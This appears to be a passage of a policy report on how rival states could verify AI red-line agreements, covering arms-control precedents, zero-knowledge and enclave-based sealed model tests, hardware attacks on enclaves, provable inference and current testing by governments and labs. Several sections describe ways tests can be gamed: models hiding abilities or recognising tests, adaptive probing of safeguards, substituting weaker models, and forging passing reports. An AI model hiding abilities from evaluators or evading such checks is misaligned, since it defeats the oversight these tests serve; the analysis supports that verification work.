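The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union, a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In the 1990s negotiators began drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would do little to catch cheats but would put business secrets and national security at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States was arguing that *m*, the least openness that deters cheating, was higher than *M*, the most it could safely allow.

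Wasil and colleagues emphasise the American concern about proprietary information. Daley adds that the talks also ran into disputes over biodefence and export controls, so secrecy was only part of the reason they failed. The technology also made compromise harder. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the rest of the plant may contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Inspectors at a chemical plant can often look for a listed substance, but a dangerous pathogen at a vaccine plant may be there for a good reason.

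Frontier models are closer to the biological case, because the same knowledge of pathogens serves both medicine and weapons. A red line could still follow the chemical example by listing specific tasks that no model may help with. The list would have to stay secret if it named the hardest steps in making a weapon.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the verification scores for 31 treaties given earlier, Wan and colleagues found that treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. There were many exceptions, such as the Open Skies treaty, which let states fly over each other's territory and scored 36, well above most low-risk treaties. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting duties and inspections triggered by set events than on deep access to models.

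This is a reasonable forecast, but the scores are little help in estimating the security cost, because none of their six components measures what an inspection exposes. The scores are also based on a treaty's terms rather than how it operated. New START scored 57, although neither side inspected the other in the treaty's last three years.

The most obvious difference from AI is that inspecting a warhead is not enough to copy it. Even if an inspector learned its full design, the inspector's country would still need uranium or plutonium and a factory, whereas a rival that copied a model's weights would have little left to build. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to tests that put the weights on the rival's machines. It is a better guide when the weights stay with the developer, because the testers then measure behaviour, as the American scientists did at Semipalatinsk. Even then,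 AI tests give away more, because a model's answers can help train another model, while knowing the size of an explosion does not help anyone build a bomb.

Missiles are also easier to count than AI models. Under START, satellites and data exchanges supplied most of the numbers, and inspectors only confirmed them. Mobile missiles had serial numbers, and inspectors at the factory gates counted new ones as they came out. A developer can copy a model to another data centre without a physical shipment that inspectors could count. Testing the declared model would not reveal the copy, just as the cable in the ground could not detect a secret explosion somewhere else. The superpowers had seismic stations and satellites to look for undeclared activity. Inspectors of AI could count chips, but they would not learn from the count what an undeclared model can do.

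The third difference is parity. Daley argues that AI agreements can use the methods of arms control but perhaps not its strategic basis, since some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. Russia's objection to sharing telemetry supports his argument, because the two sides found it harder to agree on disclosure when only one had new missiles to reveal.

But states have also found ways to even out an unequal exchange. The United States never deployed mobile long-range missiles, yet it classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile and let Moscow monitor an American plant that made part of it. It did this to persuade Moscow to accept monitors at Soviet mobile-missile plants. China could similarly offer access to unreleased models or training records in return for tests of closed American models. This would make the exchange fairer but would not reduce what the leading state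 had to reveal.

Finally, a missile's length does not change after an inspection, but a developer can retrain a model the next day, remove its filters or connect it to new tools. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the weights, could serve as a serial number, since changing any weight would almost certainly change the code. It could prove that a file is the one the testers examined, but not that the developer is running that file. Testers would also have to repeat the test for each major version. CargoScan took 21 months to bring into use, and a developer might release several new models in that time.

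The United States and Russia kept what they had learned under START, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it would stay useful for as long as the same weapons were in service, which can be decades. Frontier AI changes faster, so much of what a rival learns about a model would be out of date within a year or two. This limits the harm from letting a rival test it, although training methods that developers carry over from one model to the next would stay valuable for longer.

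### What AI testers could borrow

The inspections that worked best were narrow. The check at Votkinsk concerned 20 centimetres of missile, and the one under START concerned the number of warheads beneath a cover. Nuclear engineers went further and designed information barriers, which measure a secret object and show only whether it passes. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes the information needed to verify a treaty from the much broader information that intelligence agencies want. An AI agreement could apply the same distinction by limiting tests to named tasks and giving the other side only the result. However, judging whether a model's answer gives usable help is less clear-cut than measuring a length.

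The 1990 protocol's rules on equipment apply only partly to AI testing. Visiting scientists could safely show their hosts how the instruments worked and leave copies of some measurements, because measurements of the holes and rock revealed little about the visiting country's weapons. AI testers could share their software on the same terms, but not their test questions, which reveal much more.

Calibration seems more promising. Lamb suggested using the cable on one or more explosions to make the seismic stations more accurate. Two AI rivals could each provide an older model whose secrets have lost most of their value, and allow tests on it at every level of access. They would then learn how many forbidden abilities black-box testers miss, and could decide how much deeper access they needed to test newer models. The results would go out of date because newer models may be better at hiding abilities,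 whereas the rock under a test site hardly changes.

The Soviet idea of supplying the bomb for the other side's test site might also work better for AI than it would have for nuclear weapons. The testers could bring an open model secretly trained to have a forbidden ability, run it on the host's servers and see whether their test detected the ability. If it didn't, that would show that the method was weak or that the host had interfered. The host would not have to expose any of its own models.

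A deal should also say what happens when the agreed method fails. When the Soviets blocked the X-ray at Votkinsk, the Americans could still check by having a canister opened. If the usual AI tests broke down, testers could have the right to a few deeper examinations a year, on a copy of the model kept on the developer's premises. The number would have to be small, because each examination would expose more than an ordinary test.

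Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for technical cooperation between rivals. The experiment shows that such work can be faster than it was for the Group of Scientific Experts. In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested experiments at the two countries' nuclear test sites, and both explosions had taken place by September 1988. But by then both governments already wanted an agreement, and each had decades of experience with its own weapons. An AI version could start with models whose weights are already public, so that the first trial would put only the test questions and methods at risk.

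## Technical methods for testing a model without seeing it

Weapons inspectors can check a missile by measuring its length, but almost any good measurement of a warhead reveals something about its design. Nuclear scientists have spent decades looking for a way to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. Testing a rival's AI model poses a similar problem with two secrets to protect, because the model's owner wants to hide the model and the tester wants to hide its test questions.

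### Checking a warhead without measuring it

The older approach is the information barrier, a device whose only output is a pass or a fail. British and Norwegian scientists began working on one together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and British staff played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, so nobody handled real secrets. The device analysed the gamma rays and showed a green light if they matched the agreed pattern and a red one if not.

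Such a device still records the secret internally. The warhead's owner must be sure that inspectors cannot recover the recording later, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged the light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and hard to certify, which may reduce confidence in a future agreement.

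*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three scientists, proposes a way to avoid recording the secret at all. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The inspectors start with a reference warhead that they accept as genuine and a second object that the owner says is identical. A beam of neutrons passes through each object onto an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that the reference warhead will bring up to an agreed total, such as 5,000. If 1,200 neutrons pass through the warhead to one detector, that detector's starting count is 3,800.

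Behind a matching object, every detector then reads about 5,000. As Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains, an empty beam would give the same count. The inspectors could have written this result down in advance, so they learn nothing from it except that the objects match. If the second object is a fake that lets through 1,500 neutrons at the same point, the detector there reads 5,300.

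An owner could still cheat by loading one array to suit the fake, so the inspectors decide at random which array goes behind which object. An owner who has prepared one array for the real warhead and one for the fake will escape detection half the time. Over *n* rounds with fresh arrays, the chance of never being caught is (1/2)ⁿ, or 1 in 32 after five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

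*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a successful laboratory test of the idea, which confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors contained no electronics, so neither side had to worry about a hidden recording.

In practice, inspectors may learn slightly more than that the objects match. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a 2019 experiment in which a filter of secret composition sat in the beam with the object. According to the paper, inspectors could work out the combined mass and isotopes of the object and filter, which sets an upper limit for the object alone. Putting one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter would make that limit too high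 to be useful. As of 2023, scientists had not settled on an optimal protocol, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*.

A match also does not prove that the reference warhead is real. Inspectors could solve this problem by choosing warheads from deployed missiles. At least some of those must be genuine, so if they all match, they are all genuine. AI testers similarly struggle to know whether they have tested the right model, but they have no equally simple solution.

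### The steps of a sealed test

Testing an AI model is harder than checking whether two models are the same, which only requires comparing cryptographic hashes of their weights. To test a model, someone has to run it on the secret questions. Most designs do this in a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a chip. The chip's operator cannot read the code running in the enclave, and the enclave can attest which code ran.

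*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains where the guarantee comes from. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The chip also derives a signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into it, and uses that key to sign a hash of all the software running in the enclave. The manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

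Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a similar procedure for auditors and companies that do not trust each other. Between two rival states, a sealed test would run roughly like this:

1. The developer commits to a model by handing over a hash of its weights.
2. The two sides agree on the code that will ask the questions, grade the answers and write the report. Each side can rebuild the code from its source and work out the hash it should have.
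3. One side starts the enclave. Each side asks the chip for a signed hash of the software inside and compares it with the expected one. The request includes a fresh random number, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. The developer encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts the questions, using keys that only the enclave can unlock. Both upload their files.
5. The agreed code checks the weights against the developer's hash, runs the questions and grades the answers.
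6. The enclave signs a report that ties the hashes of the model and the questions to the result, then erases everything and shuts down.

The second step is difficult because the code may be secret. For example, the software that runs a frontier model reveals its architecture. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only basic operations from an agreed list. None of those operations can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve the code without reading all of it. But the hidden code could still weaken the model's answers, which is a greater concern between rivals than between business partners.

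### How much a result gives away

A report of 100 pass-or-fail results can take 2¹⁰⁰ different forms, so it reveals at most 100 bits of information. In general, if each report can take *N* forms, then *T* tests reveal at most

T × log₂ N bits

One hundred bits is 12.5 bytes, while the transcripts of the 500,000-answer test assumed earlier would take up about 2 gigabytes. At 100 bits a test, copying a one-terabyte model would take 80 billion tests. Even a more detailed report, with a whole-number score from 0 to 100 in each of 100 subjects, reveals at most 666 bits.

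However, some valuable secrets are very short. Twenty yes-or-no results can single out one item in a million, which is enough to locate a faulty line in a large program. The developer could find this kind of misuse in its log of an open test, but it cannot read the questions in a sealed one. The agreed code would therefore have to check inside the enclave that the questions stay within the agreed subjects.

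The bound also assumes that nothing leaves the enclave except the report. But the time a test takes, or whether it crashes, may depend on the model's secrets, so the two sides would want to release every report at a fixed time and in a fixed format.

Repeated tests weaken the protection, especially if the tester chooses each one after seeing the last result. Suppose a tester wants to know a model's success rate on some task to the nearest percentage point, and each test shows only whether the rate is above a chosen pass mark. This takes about 100 tests if all the pass marks are fixed in advance, but only seven if the tester can choose each mark after seeing the previous result, because each test can then halve the remaining range. An attacker could similarly refine a method of getting past the model's safeguards by changing it after each failure.

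The tested state could exploit repeated tests too. By submitting many slightly different versions of its model, it could learn which subjects the secret questions cover, or which kind of retraining hides an ability. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. A deal would therefore need to limit the number of tests, counting near-identical versions as one model.

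### Trials with real models

The first trials were small. In 2024, OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with the British institute and Anthropic to run five rows of a biology dataset on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Schnabl and colleagues used a larger model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave ran on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The cost of 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, while using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip multiplied it by about 22.

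The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model running on the graphics chip. Compression caused part of that gap. It might also remove a dangerous ability that the full model has, so a red-line test should use the full model.

Graphics chips with built-in enclaves have since removed most of the overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at less than 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

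In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first sealed test of one organisation's closed, frontier-class model on another organisation's secret questions. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, supplied the questions, which covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, handled the questions and answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of secret questions about harmful content.

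The test ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing.

This is good evidence that organisations on friendly terms can run a sealed test, but rivals would need stronger assurances. Google could not rebuild all of the model's software from open components, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the report on which software was running. The enclave's guarantee assumes that the cloud operator and the chip maker will not collude, but in this trial the cloud operator also owned the model.

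AVERI's staff decrypted and evaluated the model's answers, so the trial did not limit leakage as tightly as releasing only pass-or-fail results would. If rivals used this arrangement, the testers would get the model's full answers, and the developer would have no readable log of the questions.

Larger models need many chips working together. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its main memory or the direct links between chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips protect both. Trask and colleagues still regard tests across many chips as a next step.

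### What the hardware attacks broke

In September and October 2025, security researchers published three attacks on enclaves in widely used server processors.

| Attack | What it broke | Cost of the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 |
| WireTap | The signing key of Intel SGX enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
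| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and the attestation of Nvidia chips that relies on them | Under $1,000 |

All three attacks require physical access to the machine. A company renting space in a guarded data centre might accept that risk, but in a test between states, the state that houses the machine has that access and a motive to use it.

If the testing state housed the machine, a successful attack could expose the model's weights. If the tested state housed it, an attack could expose the test questions, which are easier to replace. But the tested state could also use a stolen signing key to forge a passing report for a test that never took place.

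The suppliers are a further problem because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that users have to trust the processor maker for the lowest layers of software, which are closed. China would have to rely on certificates from companies subject to American law. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of chip, so that each side can choose which result to believe. But every extra enclave holds another copy of the secrets, and a breach of any one enclave can leak them.

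Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that secure methods for basic tests were "nearly solved in theory" but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states. The 2026 trial supports their view of the methods, and the 2025 attacks support their doubt about the hardware. If the flaws in current chips cannot be fixed, they expect a solution to take several years.

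### Proofs that do not rely on a chip

Mathematical proofs could replace some of this trust in hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each answer came from it. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they do not reveal the weights. Anthropic suggests that they could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

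Such proofs used to be far too slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Based on figures in *Sable* (2026), zkLLM needed 30.2 trillionths of a second for each token and each weight in use, while FlashProve needs 0.56, although FlashProve also ran on a newer chip. FlashProve still takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

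A state could afford the computing needed for these proofs. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and the test collects 500,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the proofs would take about 7,800 hours on one H100 chip at FlashProve's rate, or about eight hours on 1,000 chips. That rate comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens, so proofs for long chains of reasoning would take more time per token.

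The weaknesses of these systems are more serious than their cost. FlashProve proves that an output came from a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song points out that the real model sometimes gives a different answer, in which case even an honest developer cannot produce a proof. Each failure depends on hidden calculations inside the model, so the pattern of failures over many questions leaks information.

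Song's own system instead proves randomly chosen parts of the real calculation. At its default settings, a company could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model, and it is not guaranteed to catch small changes to the output. A state hiding a dangerous ability might need to change only a few words, such as the crucial step in a protocol.

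The faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* produces proofs in milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights. A rival that received these proofs would see part of the model, which the test is meant to prevent.

A proof that a particular model wrote an answer does not show whether the answer is dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that depend on an outside judgement or experiment, which it calls an *oracle*. In one example, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. A buyer needs a sample to repeat the test, but the sample would reveal the molecule.

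They proved that no method can keep every check of this kind secret. Their proof uses an enormous table of random ones and zeros, with one row for each possible secret. Someone claims to know a row that contains only zeros. A checker can confirm this only by looking up that row in the real table, which reveals the secret. A checker who didn't look it up would be just as convinced by a cheat who had invented the row. The proof rules out a general method, but secret checks may still be possible for particular tests.

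The problem disappears if the oracle signs its verdicts. In a test on biological weapons, the oracle could be an expert who reads the model's answers and signs a verdict on each one. The developer could then prove to the rival state that the verdicts were genuine without showing it the answers. But the expert would see all the answers, and both states would have to trust the expert's judgement and discretion.

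### Whether it is the right model

A sealed test is of little use if the developer submits a weaker model than the one it deploys. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the deployed model in an enclave as well, so that inspectors can compare its hash with that of the tested model. Schnabl and colleagues extend this to ordinary users. Each answer would come with a signed statement that the audited model wrote it, so officials from the rival state could buy ordinary access and check the statements themselves.

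That would not work for a test of the helpful-only version, because the public uses a model with different weights. Scher and Thiergart propose *secure audit trails*, tamper-resistant records of every change to a model. These could show that the public version was made from the tested one with only a few changes. They would also help when a developer changes a model between outside testing and release, which is common. The records are not yet secure enough, because a cheat could tamper with the hardware or software that keeps them.

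Other checks need less new technology. Testers could repeat some questions on the public version of the model and see whether the results were similar. Intelligence agencies could look for signs that a state was using far more capable AI than it had declared. Scher and Thiergart think agencies might notice some economic or military uses but would find AI research and hacking harder to detect.

Baker and colleagues, whose report on verification draws on 18 expert interviews, treat the right-model problem as one part of what a state has to prove. The state has to show that its declared models are what it says they are and that they meet the agreed standard. It also has to account for everything its known data centres did and show that it has no hidden ones. A sealed test mainly addresses whether a declared model meets the standard.

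For the rest, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how loyal or careful the people involved are. A state could probably evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. One open problem is how to scan a chip and confirm that it matches its published design, which two states would need to do before either could trust the other's hardware. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and think states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would need major investment.

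### A data centre both sides trust

Two states could secure a whole building instead of relying on sealed chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides consider very unlikely to leak their secrets. If each state posted its own guards there, neither could easily open the machines to carry out attacks like those of 2025. Baker and colleagues list small clusters of this kind among the things states would still have to build.

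The two states might not need a chip they both trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes controlling the information that moves in and out of the chips instead. If a computer's only connection to the outside is a cable that both sides monitor, a chip that has been tampered with has much less opportunity to leak secrets.

The developer would still have to put its weights in a building that its rival helps to guard, which is riskier than letting the rival query the model on the developer's own servers. Placing the site in the developer's own country would reduce the risk but give the rival more reason to suspect interference. Scher and Thiergart also warn that testers at such a site may struggle to confirm that they have the right model. There is a separate dispute over who would run the site.

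Combining methods has support on both sides of the rivalry. In their November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. They caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. They also highlight research and development that both sides can trust. This matters for sealed tests because a state is unlikely to rely on an enclave that its rival designed alone.

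### What a sealed test cannot do

Skilled testers do not know all their best questions in advance. An expert on pathogens might ask about one step of a procedure, notice that the answer omits a known difficulty, and ask about that next. A sealed test prevents the expert from following up this way because it releases only the result. If the enclave also released the answers, the developer would again be handing over transcripts.

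Reading the answers also helps testers catch their own mistakes. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, the grading software could not parse some of the model's responses. Excluding them raised the model's general-knowledge score from 51.4% to 57.4%. A tester who saw only "fail" could not tell whether the model lacked an ability or had given a correct answer in an unexpected format. The tester also could not read the model's reasoning for signs that it had recognised the test.

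Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals are similarly difficult, because testers often choose the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves could support such tests, but the two sides would have to specify in detail which code testers could run and what they could see. For these tests, they suggest sending inspectors to a data centre both sides trust.

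They also raise the possibility of an "evaluations bot", an AI system that two states build together to run the whole investigation. It could read the answers, ask follow-up questions and fine-tune the model, then report only its conclusion. That would restore much of what a sealed test loses. But both states would first have to be confident that the bot was competent and that neither had secretly biased it. The bot would be easier to test than a rival's best model in one respect, because both states would own it jointly and could examine it in full.

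Until such a system exists, experts could do their open-ended work on an older or openly published model and turn what they learn into fixed questions for a sealed test of the new one. This would work best for abilities that the two models share, and could easily miss an ability that only the new model has.

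## How governments and companies test models today

Sealed testing is still experimental. The governments and companies that test frontier models today mostly rely on contracts, trust and servers that the tester does not control. This usually works because the tester and the developer are on the same side. Rival states could copy this arrangement only if it also protected them from a hostile tester.

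### The American and British institutes

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Officials from other agencies may take part in the testing, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

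The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One of them was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from most customers. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by UK AISI, found significant improvement on multi-step cyberattack simulations. So a foreign government has already tested a closed American model. But Britain is a close ally, and Anthropic had little reason to fear that British officials would use the test to attack American networks or help a competitor.

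CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the access CAISI had when it compared a Chinese model with American ones. CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so it did not need their weights. For the capability tests, it used versions without the filters that screen questions and answers. Every version of these models that it tested still had its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

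On the scale in the worked example, this access falls between level 2, the public version, and level 4, the helpful-only version with the filters off. Two equal rivals in that example needed at least level 4. CAISI, an American agency, therefore ranked American models with less access than a rival might demand to check a red line. But CAISI wanted to compare the models' abilities, not to prove that any of them lacked one, and it may get more access for its classified tests.

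The US government also runs classified tests for nuclear risks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies behind the US-China talks, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. They check whether the models could help spread nuclear and radiological weapons. The classified setting keeps the government's questions secret, but Anthropic has to trust its own government with the model. It could hardly accept the same terms from a Chinese weapons laboratory.

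Even so, the secret tests have led to filters that detect dangerous nuclear questions, which the government and Anthropic developed jointly. They are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Two rivals might find it easier to exchange a safeguard like this than the test questions used to develop it.

All of CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had previously worked at Anthropic. Asia Society calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who know how to test models lack the power to act on the results. Under a treaty, if a developer could refuse a rival state's testers, its government would have promised access that it could not provide.

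### The June 2026 framework and the order on foreign users

An executive order of June 2026 gave the American security agencies a larger role. It set up a classified process, led by these agencies in coordination with CAISI, to measure models' cyber abilities and decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers of such models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The full 30 days would be slightly longer than the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the European code.

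The benchmark is secret because its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. It can stay secret only because the government controls the testing conditions. Under a reciprocal deal, American testers would have to put similar questions to Chinese models, possibly on Chinese servers that log everything. The US government would be very reluctant to do that, since it already keeps the benchmark from the public.

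In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Asia Society, the department feared that foreign adversaries and other groups could get past the model's safeguards. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the order came on 12 June and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The analysis describes the government's new powers over releases as a licensing system in practice.

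The order suggests that Washington believes it can control the use of a model even if the weights never leave the United States. If so, an American company would need the government's permission to invite Chinese testers, and a treaty would probably have to provide for this in advance. Taken literally, a ban on all foreign nationals would also cover the British institute's staff, so even allies might need an exemption.

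The order also shows how much unsupervised access worried the government. Fable 5 was a commercial product with its safeguards on, whereas a rival checking a red line would probably want them off. A formal test would be easier to control than public sales, because the developer would know who the testers were and could record what they did. But officials who considered the public version too dangerous for foreigners would need a strong reason to give a rival the helpful-only version.

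This single order lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence of how the US government would treat testers working under a treaty. But it shows that the government can cut off foreign access within days. A rival would want a guarantee that this could not happen during a test, especially just after its testers had found something embarrassing.

It is also unclear which part of the government would give such a guarantee. Whitford (2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were worried that the government's control over releases lacked transparency and that civilian and intelligence agencies appeared not to be coordinating. American developers can ask officials they know, but a foreign government would have to rely on the written terms.

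### European and Chinese rules

The final text of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, commits the developers that sign it to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. This includes the models' written reasoning, where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Developers must not train their models on the evaluators' questions or the resulting answers without permission.

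These terms come close to what a rival would want for a basic test of a released model. In principle, they also protect the tester from a developer that wants to train its next model to pass the test. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators and can turn away anyone it considers a security risk. If two rival states gave each other that right, each could reject every tester the other proposed.

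*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) was written while the code was still in draft. It argues that both sides of an outside evaluation need privacy, because deeper access to a closed model conflicts in practice with the developer's interest in protecting it. Between rival states, that privacy would have to depend on technical protections like those in the last section.

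China already requires companies to register and test models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a flexible system that combines these requirements with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. The early rules mainly aimed to stop AI from disrupting the state's control of information. Later ones cover companion chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content and, increasingly, AI agents.

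Beijing can compel a company to submit a model for testing, but much of the testing it requires has little to do with the red lines considered here. A model could pass a test for politically forbidden content and still help someone make a pathogen. China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among its risks. But Asia Society finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, and that responsibility is divided among several ministries, the security services and newer technical networks.

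The US government has experienced testers at CAISI, but their access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The Chinese government can legally demand tests but has no obvious counterpart to CAISI. Before either could test the other's models, China would need to decide who its testers were, and the US would need to make sure it could give them access to American models.

### Rival companies as testers

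The closest thing to a test between rivals came in the summer of 2025, when two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran safety evaluations on each other's publicly available models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they also looked for a tendency to invent facts and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's makers do not want. Each company hoped to find problems that the other's own tests had missed.

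According to iAfrica, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other special access to versions of their models with fewer safeguards. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. The allegation does not establish that OpenAI misused the tests, but it shows how a dispute over ordinary commercial use can damage relations between companies that have just tested each other's models.

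In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reported that the agreement would have been legally binding and would have let each company query the other's commercial models through an application programming interface (API), the same kind of connection paying customers use. It would have excluded unreleased models, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data.

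*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests several possible obstacles. A tester could learn a model's weaknesses or train its own model on the answers. A developer that released a model after a competitor had documented a danger in it might also face large legal claims if something went wrong.

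Distillation seems the weakest of these explanations, because the deal covered only models that each company could already pay to use. The fear of liability is more plausible. A roughly similar concern applies between states, because a written warning from a rival would make it harder for a government to deny knowing about a breach.

Between states, the promise not to keep data would be as hard to enforce as a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping it could also make the test less useful, because if testers found a breach and then deleted the transcript, the tested state could deny that the model had given the answer. A log held by both sides, or a signed report from a sealed test, would solve that problem but leave a lasting record of what the test revealed.

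The failure of two American companies to agree on such a modest test does not show that two hostile states would fail too. Nobody outside the companies knows why the deal failed, and they had managed an informal version the year before. Each state would also get limits on its rival's models in return for accepting tests, whereas neither company was asking the other to stop building anything.

It is safer to infer only that the companies were willing to test models already on sale and, in 2025, to remove some of those models' safeguards. The terms did not cover unreleased models in either year. In the earlier comparison with distillation campaigns, testing unreleased models exposed the most. A red line that covers models before release would require rival states to go further than these two companies did, with less legal protection.

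### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Companies also worry about testers who have no models of their own. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

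The companies were especially worried about *embedded evaluators*, who work inside a laboratory and could take what they learn to a competitor. Proposed precautions included having laboratory staff watch the evaluators and preventing an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once. Neither would help much against a rival state, whose testers could pass on what they remembered after returning home.

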